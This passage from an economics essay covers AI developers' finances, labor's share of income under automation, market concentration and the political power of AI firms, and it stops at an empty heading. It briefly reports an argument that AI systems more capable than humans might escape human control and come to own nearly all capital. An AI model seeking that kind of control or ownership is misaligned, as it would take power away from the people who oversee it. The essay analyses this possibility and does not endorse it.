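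Training costs make any one year's result hard to interpret. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that brings in $2 billion the next year, after the cost of running it, and spends $3 billion that year training a successor. The accounts for that year show a loss of $1 billion, even though the first model brought in twice what it cost to train. The successor might go on to bring in $6 billion, or only $2 billion if a rival releases something better, which is less than it cost to train. The accounts look the same in both cases until the following year.

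OpenAI's results are worse. Its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Landymore adds that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so when sales are growing quickly it exceeds four times the quarter's revenue, which here is $40 billion. It also assumes that monthly revenue will stay the same.

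### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's October filing left the total for its compute commitments blank, and reporters who read it published very different figures. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the total at $441 billion, Forlini at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. On November 2 the company gave a total of $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists its parts. The company raised the total to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

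| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $441bn | The 70 percent of seven contracts, worth $630 billion together, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $542bn–$567bn | $417 billion of agreements with various providers, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips from 2028 to 2031 |
| About $800bn | Close to the sum of three figures in the October filing: purchase commitments, leases not yet started, and agreements made after June |
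| $895.4bn | Purchase commitments and leases signed up to the end of September and afterwards |
| $900.9bn | The same measure, updated on November 10 |

The three October figures of $265.6 billion, $321.4 billion and about $245 billion add up to about $832 billion. Global Data Center Hub (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the filing's measures overlap, so adding them isn't strictly valid. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the last day of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the purchase commitments of $54.6 billion and unstarted leases of $50.2 billion that Anthropic reported for that date.

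The November totals are the most complete, but about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated, which leaves about $680 billion firm. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion because those contracts fix no dollar amount. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. If compute keeps taking 58 percent of revenue, spending $105 billion a year on it would require annual sales of about $180 billion, 2.7 times the third quarter's pace.

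Fixed commitments make a developer's profit swing much more than its revenue in percentage terms. A company with $180 billion in sales, $105 billion of committed compute and $40 billion of other costs would earn $35 billion. With the same costs, it would lose $1 billion if sales were a fifth lower and earn $71 billion if they were a fifth higher. Its compute suppliers would receive $105 billion in every case, as long as it could pay.

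Anthropic's customers have made no such promises, as Kahn (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and five customers accounted for about a quarter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected. At the end of September, it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit, about twice what falls due in the following year.

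Sean counts $276.2 billion of the commitments as minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it uses less capacity. Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, but it has already committed by contract a large part of its future revenue to companies in other layers of the industry.

### The size of these profits beside the economy

Nvidia's annualized profit of $261 billion is about 0.8 percent of U.S. GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. Before tax, as the national accounts measure profit, it would be nearer 1 percent. Labor's share has fallen by 4.5 to 6 percentage points since 2000, and most of that fall happened when Nvidia was a small maker of graphics chips for video games. Even if all of Nvidia's profit had come out of wages, it would account for less than a quarter of the fall.

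The true figure must be smaller, because some of Nvidia's customers are abroad. When a data center in another country buys Nvidia's chips and Nvidia books the profit at home, American income rises and labor's share falls, but no American worker has lost anything. Profit that Nvidia books in a foreign subsidiary is not part of American GDP.

Nvidia could explain more of the drop in labor's share over the past year alone. Its annualized profit has grown by about $130 billion. If that were added to business output of roughly $24 trillion and none of it went to workers, labor's share would fall by about 0.3 points, a third of the estimated drop over the same period. This is again an upper limit, for the same reasons.

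The developers are too small to matter yet. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or about a third of one percent of GDP at an annual rate. Their profits could not have exceeded that even if they had no costs, and they actually lost $11.5 billion.

Some of the chip profits come from investors who cover the two developers' losses. OpenAI paid for about half of its spending with investors' money, and much of AI developers' spending goes to compute. Nvidia's data center sales were about four times the two developers' combined revenue. The two figures needn't match, because chips last for several years and have many other uses, but the gap means that adopters' payments to those developers have so far covered only a small part of what the chips cost. Nvidia's profits today probably come more from shareholders and advertising businesses than from the wages of workers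 replaced by models.

### Why an investment boom raises profit early

Accounts exaggerate profit while companies are building data centers because of when they record costs. A company that sells servers records its profit on the day of the sale, but the buyer treats the servers as an asset and deducts their price gradually as depreciation, typically over about five years.

In the table, purchases of servers double each year for four years and then drop by half. Sellers make a profit of 75 cents on each dollar of sales, and buyers write the servers off in five equal yearly parts, starting in the year of purchase. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

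| Year | Server purchases | Sellers' profit | Buyers' depreciation | Effect on total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 140 | 160 |
| 4 | 800 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 400 | 300 | 380 | −80 |

The last column leaves out whatever the servers earn. Buyers purchase as much in year 5 as in year 3, but the effect on total profit falls from plus 300 to minus 80. To keep total profit at its year 3 level, the servers would have to earn 380 more than they did that year, after power and staff costs.

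Nvidia's customers buy about $430 billion of data center equipment a year at the pace of its last quarter. Writing off one year's purchases over five years is an expense of $86 billion a year. If the chips are useful for only three years, the expense rises to $143 billion a year, and buyers who assumed five years have overstated their profits.

Most measures of labor's share are calculated before depreciation, so the buyers' later depreciation deductions don't raise it again. Labor's share would recover when chip sales fell, unless the servers by then earned enough to replace the chip sellers' profit. An analyst who sees corporate profits rise as labor's share falls during a building boom should therefore check how much of the profit comes from selling equipment to other companies. Those profits show that the buyers expect AI to be profitable, which is weaker evidence of returns to AI than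 actual profits from AI would be.

### What pushes the industry toward few developers

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2024) describe fierce competition among developers of large models today and explain why it might not last. A model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, and the same model can serve lawyers, programmers and teachers, so the developer with the most customers can spread the training cost most thinly. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip toward one or two leaders, and that companies working in several layers of the industry could squeeze out rivals.

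The number of developers that can cover high training costs depends on the size of the market. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, developers keep half of that after the cost of serving customers, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. Five developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $25 billion, only two can, but if spending on models also grows to $500 billion, ten can. Concentration rises only when the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market.

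Anthropic's accounts give mixed evidence on whether the market is growing faster than the cost of compute. Its compute cost fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026, but in the third quarter compute spending grew 77 percent and revenue 47 percent. Part of the rise in spending was a temporary premium on compute bought at short notice, and one quarter doesn't establish a trend.

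Compute may be a higher barrier to entry than its price suggests. Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. Amodei has said a developer must reserve capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. A company with $147 billion in cash and credit can do this, but a newcomer would have to persuade landlords and chip makers to accept its promise to pay.

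Data could have the same effect if a developer learns from which of its model's code programmers accept or reject. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conceded that a developer could gain a lasting lead this way. AI that speeds up AI research would make any lead harder to close.

Talent is different, because scarce researchers can demand much of the profit. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. After paying for compute, it had $7.1 billion left in the third quarter, which is an annual rate of about $5.4 million per employee. However that money is divided, it stays among a few people, but the part that goes to staff as salaries and shares counts as labor income. If a small group of researchers earned fortunes, a country's labor share could hold steady while being divided very unequally among workers.

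Some of Anthropic's partners are already vertically integrated, meaning that each owns several layers of the industry. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Nearly half of its revenue comes through their marketplaces. Anthropic told investors that these partners might put their own need for compute first, and that what they learn about its business could help them compete with it. In response, Anthropic leases chips directly and houses them in dedicated data centers, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, which moves it further into the layers below model development. Nvidia is moving into the layers above chips and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models.

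Integration can also strengthen competition among developers. A cloud company that invests in a developer gives it money and machines it could not have obtained alone. Each of the three cloud companies also has a reason to keep several developers in business, so that none can dictate terms.

### What keeps a developer's lead short

Press reports at the time put OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2025 at about $4.3 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's $1.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. An industry with two large sellers looks highly concentrated in any single year, but the leader changed in little more than a year. Anthropic may lose its lead too. Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to a strong new OpenAI model, though he expects growth to pick up.

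Open-weight models limit what the leading AI companies can charge, because anyone with the hardware can run them and pay only for computing. The further these models trail the best closed ones, the more the leading companies can charge. Comparisons of the two usually rely on benchmark scores, which may miss differences in reliability that matter to a business.

Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to train and brings in $1 billion a month more than it costs to run, until an open-weight model matches it and the price drops to the cost of computing. With a three-month lead, the developer recovers $3 billion and loses $2 billion. With a six-month lead, it makes $1 billion. To keep earning that margin once its model is matched, the developer must have the next one ready, which means paying for training again. Older models thus lose value much as Barkai's laptops do, and part of a developer's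 heavy spending only maintains its position.

But customers have not behaved as the example predicts. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, even though customers could have switched to open-weight models. Its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies seem willing to pay for the best model, at least for work such as coding where a mistake is expensive, and for some the savings may not be worth the trouble of switching. This growth doesn't prove that customers are loyal, because the whole market was growing quickly and only a period of slow growth would test their loyalty.

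If open-weight models drive the price of using AI down to the cost of running it, customers would get the savings, but owners of scarce chips and data centers could still charge above their own costs. Nvidia, which sells the chips, may give away its own models because cheaper models increase demand for computing.

### The share that innovators usually keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that the people who created new technology kept about 2.2 percent of its benefits in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

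He explained the figure with two estimates. Innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the gain from an innovation, and that share then fades by about 20 percent a year as others imitate them. A simplified version of his reasoning is

$$\text{share kept} = \alpha \times \frac{r}{r + \lambda}$$

where α is the initial share, λ is the rate at which it fades, and *r* is the rate at which people discount future gains. With *r* at 9 percent, this gives 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or about 2.2 percent. The table shows what other values would imply.

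| Initial share of the gain | Fades each year by | Share kept in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19.3% |
| 50% | Almost entirely, within months | About 1% |

The last row describes a developer that charges half of what its model is worth and loses its advantage after three months on average. Despite the high price, it keeps a smaller share of the value than Nordhaus's typical innovator, unless it continues to produce new models that renew its advantage.

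AI could differ from the inventions in Nordhaus's data. A rival can buy a new machine and take it apart, but customers of a closed model use it over the internet and never receive a copy. A developer can also charge a bank more than a student, which lets it collect more of what each customer would pay. And Nordhaus's figure is an average over thousands of innovations, most of which earned their creators nothing. Companies with lasting control of something essential, as Nvidia seems to have for now, have done far better.

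Investors appear to expect AI developers to keep far more than the average 2.2 percent of the gains from their products. Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, the press reported that it was aiming for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At 20 times annual profit, a common price for an established company, that valuation requires a profit of $75 billion to $100 billion a year. If Anthropic kept 2.2 percent of the gains from its models, they would have to total $3.4 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or 11 to 14 percent of American GDP. If it kept 20 percent, $375 billion to $500 billion would be enough.

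## Projecting from past automation to advanced AI

Anthropic's investors will be right only if AI comes to do far more of the economy's work than it does now. Economists usually project the effect on workers by treating AI as a large increase in *effective capital*, the stock of machines and software adjusted for how much each unit can do. The result depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

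Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income, owners of capital receive 40 percent, and nobody earns economic profit. Effective capital per worker then grows tenfold. With σ for the elasticity,

$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labor's share}} = \frac{40}{60} \times 10^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

At an elasticity of 1.5, the exponent is 1/3 and the last term is 2.15. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 1.44, so labor's share of income is 1/2.44, or 41 percent.

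| Elasticity | Labor share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 41% | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 32% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Infinite (machines replace people perfectly) | 13% | 4.6 times | Unchanged |

The disputed past estimates of the elasticity range from about 0.8 to 1.25, which would leave labor's share at 73 and 49 percent respectively. More research on the past won't narrow that range for AI, because the elasticity describes what machines could do when economists measured it. A warehouse with one forklift per driver gains little from buying a second for each driver, so a study of warehouses finds a low elasticity. If software learns to drive forklifts, the second one becomes as useful as the first and the elasticity jumps. Data from warehouses with human drivers could not have predicted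 that jump. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI work combine, though its creators expect the real pattern to change over time.

Rognlie (2016) distinguishes the elasticity before depreciation, which most studies estimate, from the elasticity after it, which determines whether owners' share of income after depreciation rises as they accumulate capital. If capital receives 40 percent of output and depreciation takes 16 of those points, an elasticity of 1.25 before depreciation is only about 0.9 after it, so accumulating more capital would reduce owners' share of net income. The elasticity before depreciation would have to exceed 1.4 for their share to rise, and that threshold would be higher for equipment that loses its value as fast as AI chips do.

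### When wages fall

Wages rise in every row of the table except the last, where they stay the same. In this formula, giving workers more machines never lowers their pay, even when labor's share collapses. Wages can fall only if AI competes with people for something scarce.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* separates physical capital, such as laboratories, robots and chips, from thinking work, which either people or AI can do. In that setup, if physical capital stays fixed, more AI lowers wages when

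$$\sigma_{AI} > \frac{\sigma_K}{s_K}$$

σ<sub>AI</sub> is how readily AI replaces people in thinking work, and σ<sub>K</sub> is how readily physical capital replaces thinking work, whether done by AI or people. *s<sub>K</sub>* is physical capital's share of income. If *s<sub>K</sub>* is 0.4, the threshold is 1.25 when σ<sub>K</sub> is 0.5 and 2.5 when σ<sub>K</sub> is 1.

For example, if a laboratory has 20 benches and 20 chemists, AI chemists that can also run experiments compete for the benches, and an extra human chemist adds less than before. If the laboratory adds benches as fast as it adds AI, that competition disappears and wages don't fall. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) derives a threshold of this kind from a fuller model and finds that it lies well above standard estimates of the elasticity between labor and AI. Those estimates come from technology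 that could not do most of a person's job, so they offer limited reassurance.

### The case for a labor share near zero

In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published the most widely discussed projection, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth concentrates without limit unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it.

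Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital accumulation limited its own effect on inequality. As investors bought more machines, each machine earned less because there were too few people to work with it, and each worker became more valuable. They compare capital with wells in a desert. The families who own the wells are rich while water is scarce, but if they all keep digging, the price of water eventually falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everyone else.

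Full automation would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel define it as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not need them. Adding robots would then no longer create a shortage of people to work with them, and the share of income going to the robots' owners would approach 100 percent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, likewise concludes that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically and lower labor's share under a wide range of assumptions.

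Once wages are a negligible part of income, income is distributed as wealth is. The American Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could rise further because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

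The gap would then keep widening. Suppose one family earns 10 percent a year on its wealth and saves 80 percent of that income, while another earns 8 percent and saves half. Their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 percent a year, and after 50 years the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's is 6.6 times what it was. A poor family could once recover through its children's wages, just as a poor country could grow quickly by giving its workers better equipment. Neither route would work if labor earned almost nothing. Heirs would still squander some fortunes, but longer lives and family trusts could make that rarer.

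None of these steps requires AI developers to earn unusual profits. Trammell and Patel expect most of the profit from the technology to go to the owners of whatever people use alongside it, as happened with railroads. They do expect private companies to matter, because small investors can't easily buy into them. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

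### Whether capital can keep growing

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income to perhaps 50, 60 or 70 percent, though he doubts it would reach 100. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, a 100 percent share requires capital per worker to grow without limit. But investors add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its own loss of value, plus perhaps 3 percent a year for waiting. Albrecht suggests that leading AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly through obsolescence, in which case the next machine would have to earn 33 cents a year per dollar invested, however many machines already exist.

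Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, and a dollar of machinery would produce 20 cents a year even with almost no workers. If investors require a return of 33 cents a year, investment stops when capital's share of income reaches 20/33, or 61 percent. If they require only 13 cents, investment never stops and labor's share heads toward zero.

However, obsolescence is a weak basis for this objection. A machine becomes obsolete because a new one does the same work for less. If 25 of the 30 points come from obsolescence, a machine that costs a dollar today will cost 56 cents in two years. A buyer will then need it to earn only 19 cents, which is below 20, so investment will resume. If progress ended instead, so would obsolescence, and the machine would have to earn only 8 cents.

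Albrecht's other reasons are better. Land, energy or materials could run short and lower the return on each new machine. In an interview published by Forethought, a research organization, one researcher estimates that an economy of self-replicating machines could double in size about once a year if labor were free. Growth that fast would need returns far above 33 percent, though the estimate doesn't show how long they would last. Customers could also lose interest in what the extra machines make. Trammell has described Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, as evidence that people run out of valuable uses for computation almost as fast as engineers make it cheaper.

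### Demand for human work

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, replies that people will pay for work because a person did it. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 percent did. Machines replaced the farmers, and people created jobs nobody had imagined. Thompson also asks why owning robots would matter to someone who already had every material thing they wanted.

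The economist Alex Imas has tried to make this argument precise. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects spending to move toward a "relational sector", where the human element is part of what customers buy. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to machines and still be paid to explain the result to the patient. In June 2026, Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people offered much more for a one-of-a-kind art print made by a person than for one made by AI. Offers for the human print fell sharply when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies made no difference to offers for the AI print.

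Trammell agrees that such preferences could keep labor's share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* sets out an example in which the satisfaction people get from machine-made goods, *K*, and human-made goods, *L*, is

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Each extra unit of machine-made goods or human work is worth less than the last. With one unit of each, machine-made goods take 91 percent of spending and labor gets 9 percent. If machine-made goods rise to ten units while human work stays at one, they become so cheap that labor gets 99 percent.

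But machines can also make new kinds of goods. If the tenfold increase consists of ten different products, each as desirable as the first and each available in the original quantity, labor's share falls from 9 percent to 1 percent. Trammell thinks this is closer to what has happened before. In June 2026 he told Patel that an observer in medieval Mongolia might have expected people to tire of horses, yogurt and tents and spend everything on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. He adds that people who never lose interest in owning more capital will save the most, so over time their preferences will determine more of what the economy makes.

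Economists have hardly any data on how much people will pay for a human to do the work. One art print is thin evidence, and the medieval example involves machines that still needed many workers to build and run them. Trammell concludes that labor's share will probably approach zero, and he takes no position on whether wages will rise.

### Who would own the capital

Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows if machines replace all labor and wealthy people keep compounding their wealth. But he objects that the argument also assumes, without saying so, that people would stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, remain the main owners of capital, and enforce property claims on an enormous scale. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would earn better returns than people and end up with nearly everything. Thompson also finds it odd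 to assume that 2025 property law would survive such a change.

These objections dispute the claim that today's wealthy would own the capital, but not how income would be divided between labor and capital. Trammell and Patel said they aimed to explore what follows from Piketty's model in an economy driven by capital, not to cover every effect of advanced AI. Their projection is therefore conditional on humans owning the capital, and it gives little reason to think that condition will hold.

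### Tasks that machines can't do

Everything so far concerns an economy that machines could run alone. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that tasks which still need people could hold back the whole economy for a long time. In their model, every product requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Even if the cost of one task fell to zero, output would rise only a little, because the slowest of the other tasks, which they call weak links, would limit it.

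If AI did a share *s* of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma_T/(1-\sigma_T)}$$

where σ<sub>T</sub> is the elasticity between tasks. For *s* of one-third, roughly half of what workers do, output rises by less than a fifth when σ<sub>T</sub> is 0.3. It rises by 50 percent when σ<sub>T</sub> is 0.5 and more than triples when σ<sub>T</sub> is 0.75.

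Weak links also protect labor's share of income. Each newly automated task moves income to the owners of machines, but when machines improve at a task they already do, that task gets cheaper and takes a smaller part of spending. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. They got the task figures by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic, so those exact percentages deserve little trust.

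They then ran the model forward under three assumptions. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero. If machines become able to do every task within a finite time, it rises to 100 percent. If the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears, it settles at about 37 percent. All three versions match American history since 1950, and their growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Past data therefore can't show which future is coming, even if we knew every past elasticity exactly.

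The timing depends on how fast machines improve. In the version that continues the historical trends of American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their old trend. When Jones and Tonetti assume that the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, with machines gaining on people by 9.5 percent a year at any given task, full automation makes growth explode around 2060. Estimates by Korinek and McKelvey, which Yango cites, suggest that AI is improving much faster. American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000 percent, so output per dollar rose almost ninefold each year. But these estimates measure gains in what AI already does, not progress on the weak links, which involve what it can't yet do.

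Trammell and Patel have a good reply to the idea that some tasks will always need people. If people became the bottleneck, their pay would keep rising, and so would the reward for building a machine to replace them. Patel also suggests that a production line designed for AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people might leave people out because waiting for them would cost too much. And if the bottleneck is instead chips, electricity or building permits, the extra income goes to their owners, which does nothing to protect labor's share.

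### Three ways to divide the gains

As at Harbor Lock, the same fall in labor's share can occur with very different profits. Suppose an economy has an income of $100. Workers receive $60, owners of capital receive $40, and there is no economic profit. AI then takes over work that earned people $30, and for now those people find no other jobs.

| Who gains | Hardware cost of the AI's work | Price of the AI's work | Labor share | Cost of capital, share of income | Economic profit, share of income | Price of the same goods |
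|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of hardware | $27 | $27 | 31% | 69% | 0% | $97 |
| A few developers | $6 | $27 | 31% | 47% | 22% | $97 |
| Customers | $6 | $6 | 39% | 61% | 0% | $76 |

Income will go to owners of hardware only if AI models are interchangeable and the work needs a lot of expensive equipment. Competition among developers then pushes the price down to the cost of running the model, and nearly all of the money pays for chips, buildings and power. Capital's share of income is high even though the AI market is competitive, which is the outcome *Redistributive Policies* projects once AI can do all essential thinking work. Software can multiply faster than hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. If thinking work and hardware are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in thinking work relative to hardware raises hardware's share of income from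 40 to 87 percent. Part of that share could be economic profit for a dominant chip maker, as Nvidia's accounts already suggest.

Profit goes to a few developers only if they can do something that rivals can't copy for years. The developer in the table charges $27, just below what the human workers cost, for work that costs it $6.

Customers gain when rival models are just as good and hardware is cheap too. The goods that used to cost $100 cost $76, so people who kept their jobs can buy 32 percent more with their pay. Displaced workers gain only if they find other work, own some capital, or are given money to spend.

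Imas compares electricity with social media. Con Edison, the utility that serves New York City, has a monopoly, yet most of the benefit of electricity goes to the people and firms who use it, partly because regulators set its rates. Social media companies kept much more of the value of a product that nearly everyone uses. AI could resemble either, and the number of suppliers alone won't determine which.

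### Whether a leader can stay ahead

The strongest reason to expect lasting profit for one developer is that AI can help build better AI. A developer with a better model does research faster, improves the model again, and widens its lead. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would accelerate economic growth, but that doesn't show whether one company would stay ahead.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, three months apart. At first each improves its model by one step a month, so the follower trails by three steps. If AI raises the pace to five steps a month for both, the follower still reaches each level three months late but now trails by 15 steps. If customers pay mainly for the best model, the leader could earn more from the same three-month lead.

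Whether the lead also grows in percentage terms depends on how quickly research gets harder. Jones and Tonetti assume that doubling the stock of ideas means it takes eight times the research effort to keep the same growth rate. With that assumption,

$$\text{growth rate of ideas} \propto \frac{\text{research effort}}{(\text{stock of ideas})^3}$$

If each developer's progress followed this rule, the leader would pull away only if a 1 percent better model raised its effective research effort by more than 3 percent. Otherwise, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would outweigh the help from better AI, and the follower would close the gap in percentage terms. The 3 percent figure is based on research across the whole economy, and AI research may be easier or harder. Experiments also need computing power, which limits progress if a developer can't buy enough.

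A leader can also lengthen its lead by spending its higher revenue on more computers or keeping its best model for its own researchers. Learning from customers would help it more if models kept learning while they work, as Patel suggests they might. All of these advantages depend on the follower being unable to match the leader's money, computers or customers, or to learn from its discoveries.

The public evidence from 2026 so far suggests that competitors can catch up with the leader, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and then its own growth slowed. Imas argued in June that if open models stay six to nine months behind the leading models, everyone will have access to human-level AI within months of its invention. But the shortage of computing capacity protects developers that have already reserved it. This evidence concerns products on sale. Outsiders can't observe how much a developer's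 best internal model speeds up its research, which is where a lasting lead would begin.

### Signs that would tell them apart

| What to measure | Owners of hardware gain | A few developers gain | Customers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a leading model after rivals match it | Falls to the cost of running it, which stays high | Rivals rarely match it, and the price stays far above cost | Falls to the cost of running it, which keeps falling |
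| Developers' profit over several models, after training | Ordinary | High and lasting | Ordinary |
| Time rivals need to catch up | Stable or shorter | Longer | Stable or shorter |
| Spending on computing hardware, as a share of GDP | Rises | Rises less than developers' revenue | Flat or falls |
| Prices of services in which AI does most of the work | Fall a little | Fall a little | Fall a lot |

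Developers' prices can mislead over a year or two. *Redistributive Policies* suggests that the industry may be charging little now to grow quickly, in which case a monopoly could follow. Profit over several generations of models is a better guide because it includes the cost of staying ahead.

Trammell proposes capital's share of income along a product's whole supply chain as another sign of the move toward full automation. A robot may assemble a server without help, but people still earned wages designing the server's chips, mining its metals and building the robot. For American computers and electronics, capital's share of the whole chain has stayed at about 50 percent. If it rose toward 100 percent for an important product, machines would be close to making that product without people, and estimates from past automation would no longer be a guide. The measure doesn't distinguish profit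 from the cost of capital, so it can't show whether the gains go to developers.

Computer rental prices can help show whether the gains from AI are going to hardware owners or to the leading developer. For decades, computing became cheaper so quickly that its share of the economy fell even as the number of transistors grew enormously, according to a calculation Patel attributes to Jones. But Patel observed in June 2026 that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. If rents stay high while rival models remain close to the best one, the gains are going to hardware owners. If rents fall and the leading developer doesn't lower its prices, it is keeping the savings.

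## Judging what concentration would mean for safety

Suppose the price and profit figures eventually show that a few developers are keeping most of the gains from AI. Their owners would be very rich, but it would be more dangerous if they could also make decisions that nobody else could refuse or reverse. That power doesn't rise and fall with profit. Con Edison has a monopoly, but regulators set its rates. A developer could lose money every year and still have the only model that can break into another country's military networks.

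Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI can do any mental work a person can, the market for models will be the entire economy, and a company that dominates it will gain political and social influence as well as control over prices. They therefore want competition policy to serve as a check on power. But they don't explain how market share would turn into control over other people. Other writers have tried to, and the evidence for their explanations varies widely in strength.

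### Political money and government suppliers

The most familiar route is political spending. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks campaign money, put the cost of the 2024 federal elections at about $16 billion, and Nvidia earned four times that in a single quarter of 2026. Concentration also gives companies more reason to spend. Suppose a favorable law is worth $10 billion to an industry and takes a $1 billion campaign to pass. If 200 equal firms share the benefit, each gains $50 million, so none will pay for the campaign alone. If two firms share it, each gains $5 billion, and either would pay for the campaign alone. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning in 1965 to explain why small groups often get their way against large ones.

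It is less clear that the money changes government decisions. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why American companies give politicians so little when government decisions are worth so much to them. They found few signs that contributions change how legislators vote. That finding may be out of date, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies can spend without limit on independent campaigns. AI money has also gone to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter rules. If one developer had most of the industry's money, it might face no such opposition.

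A government could also come to depend on a developer for essential work, such as defending its own networks. Officials would then hesitate to restrict that company, especially if the alternatives were poor. An agency whose second-best supplier is three months behind the best one loses little by switching. If the second-best supplier is three years behind, or the agency let its own staff go when it bought the software, it may be unable to switch.

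So far governments have had more power than their AI suppliers. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh 2026). But several developers had models of similar quality at the time, so the episode is poor evidence of what officials would dare to do if only one developer had models that good.

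### When workers are no longer needed

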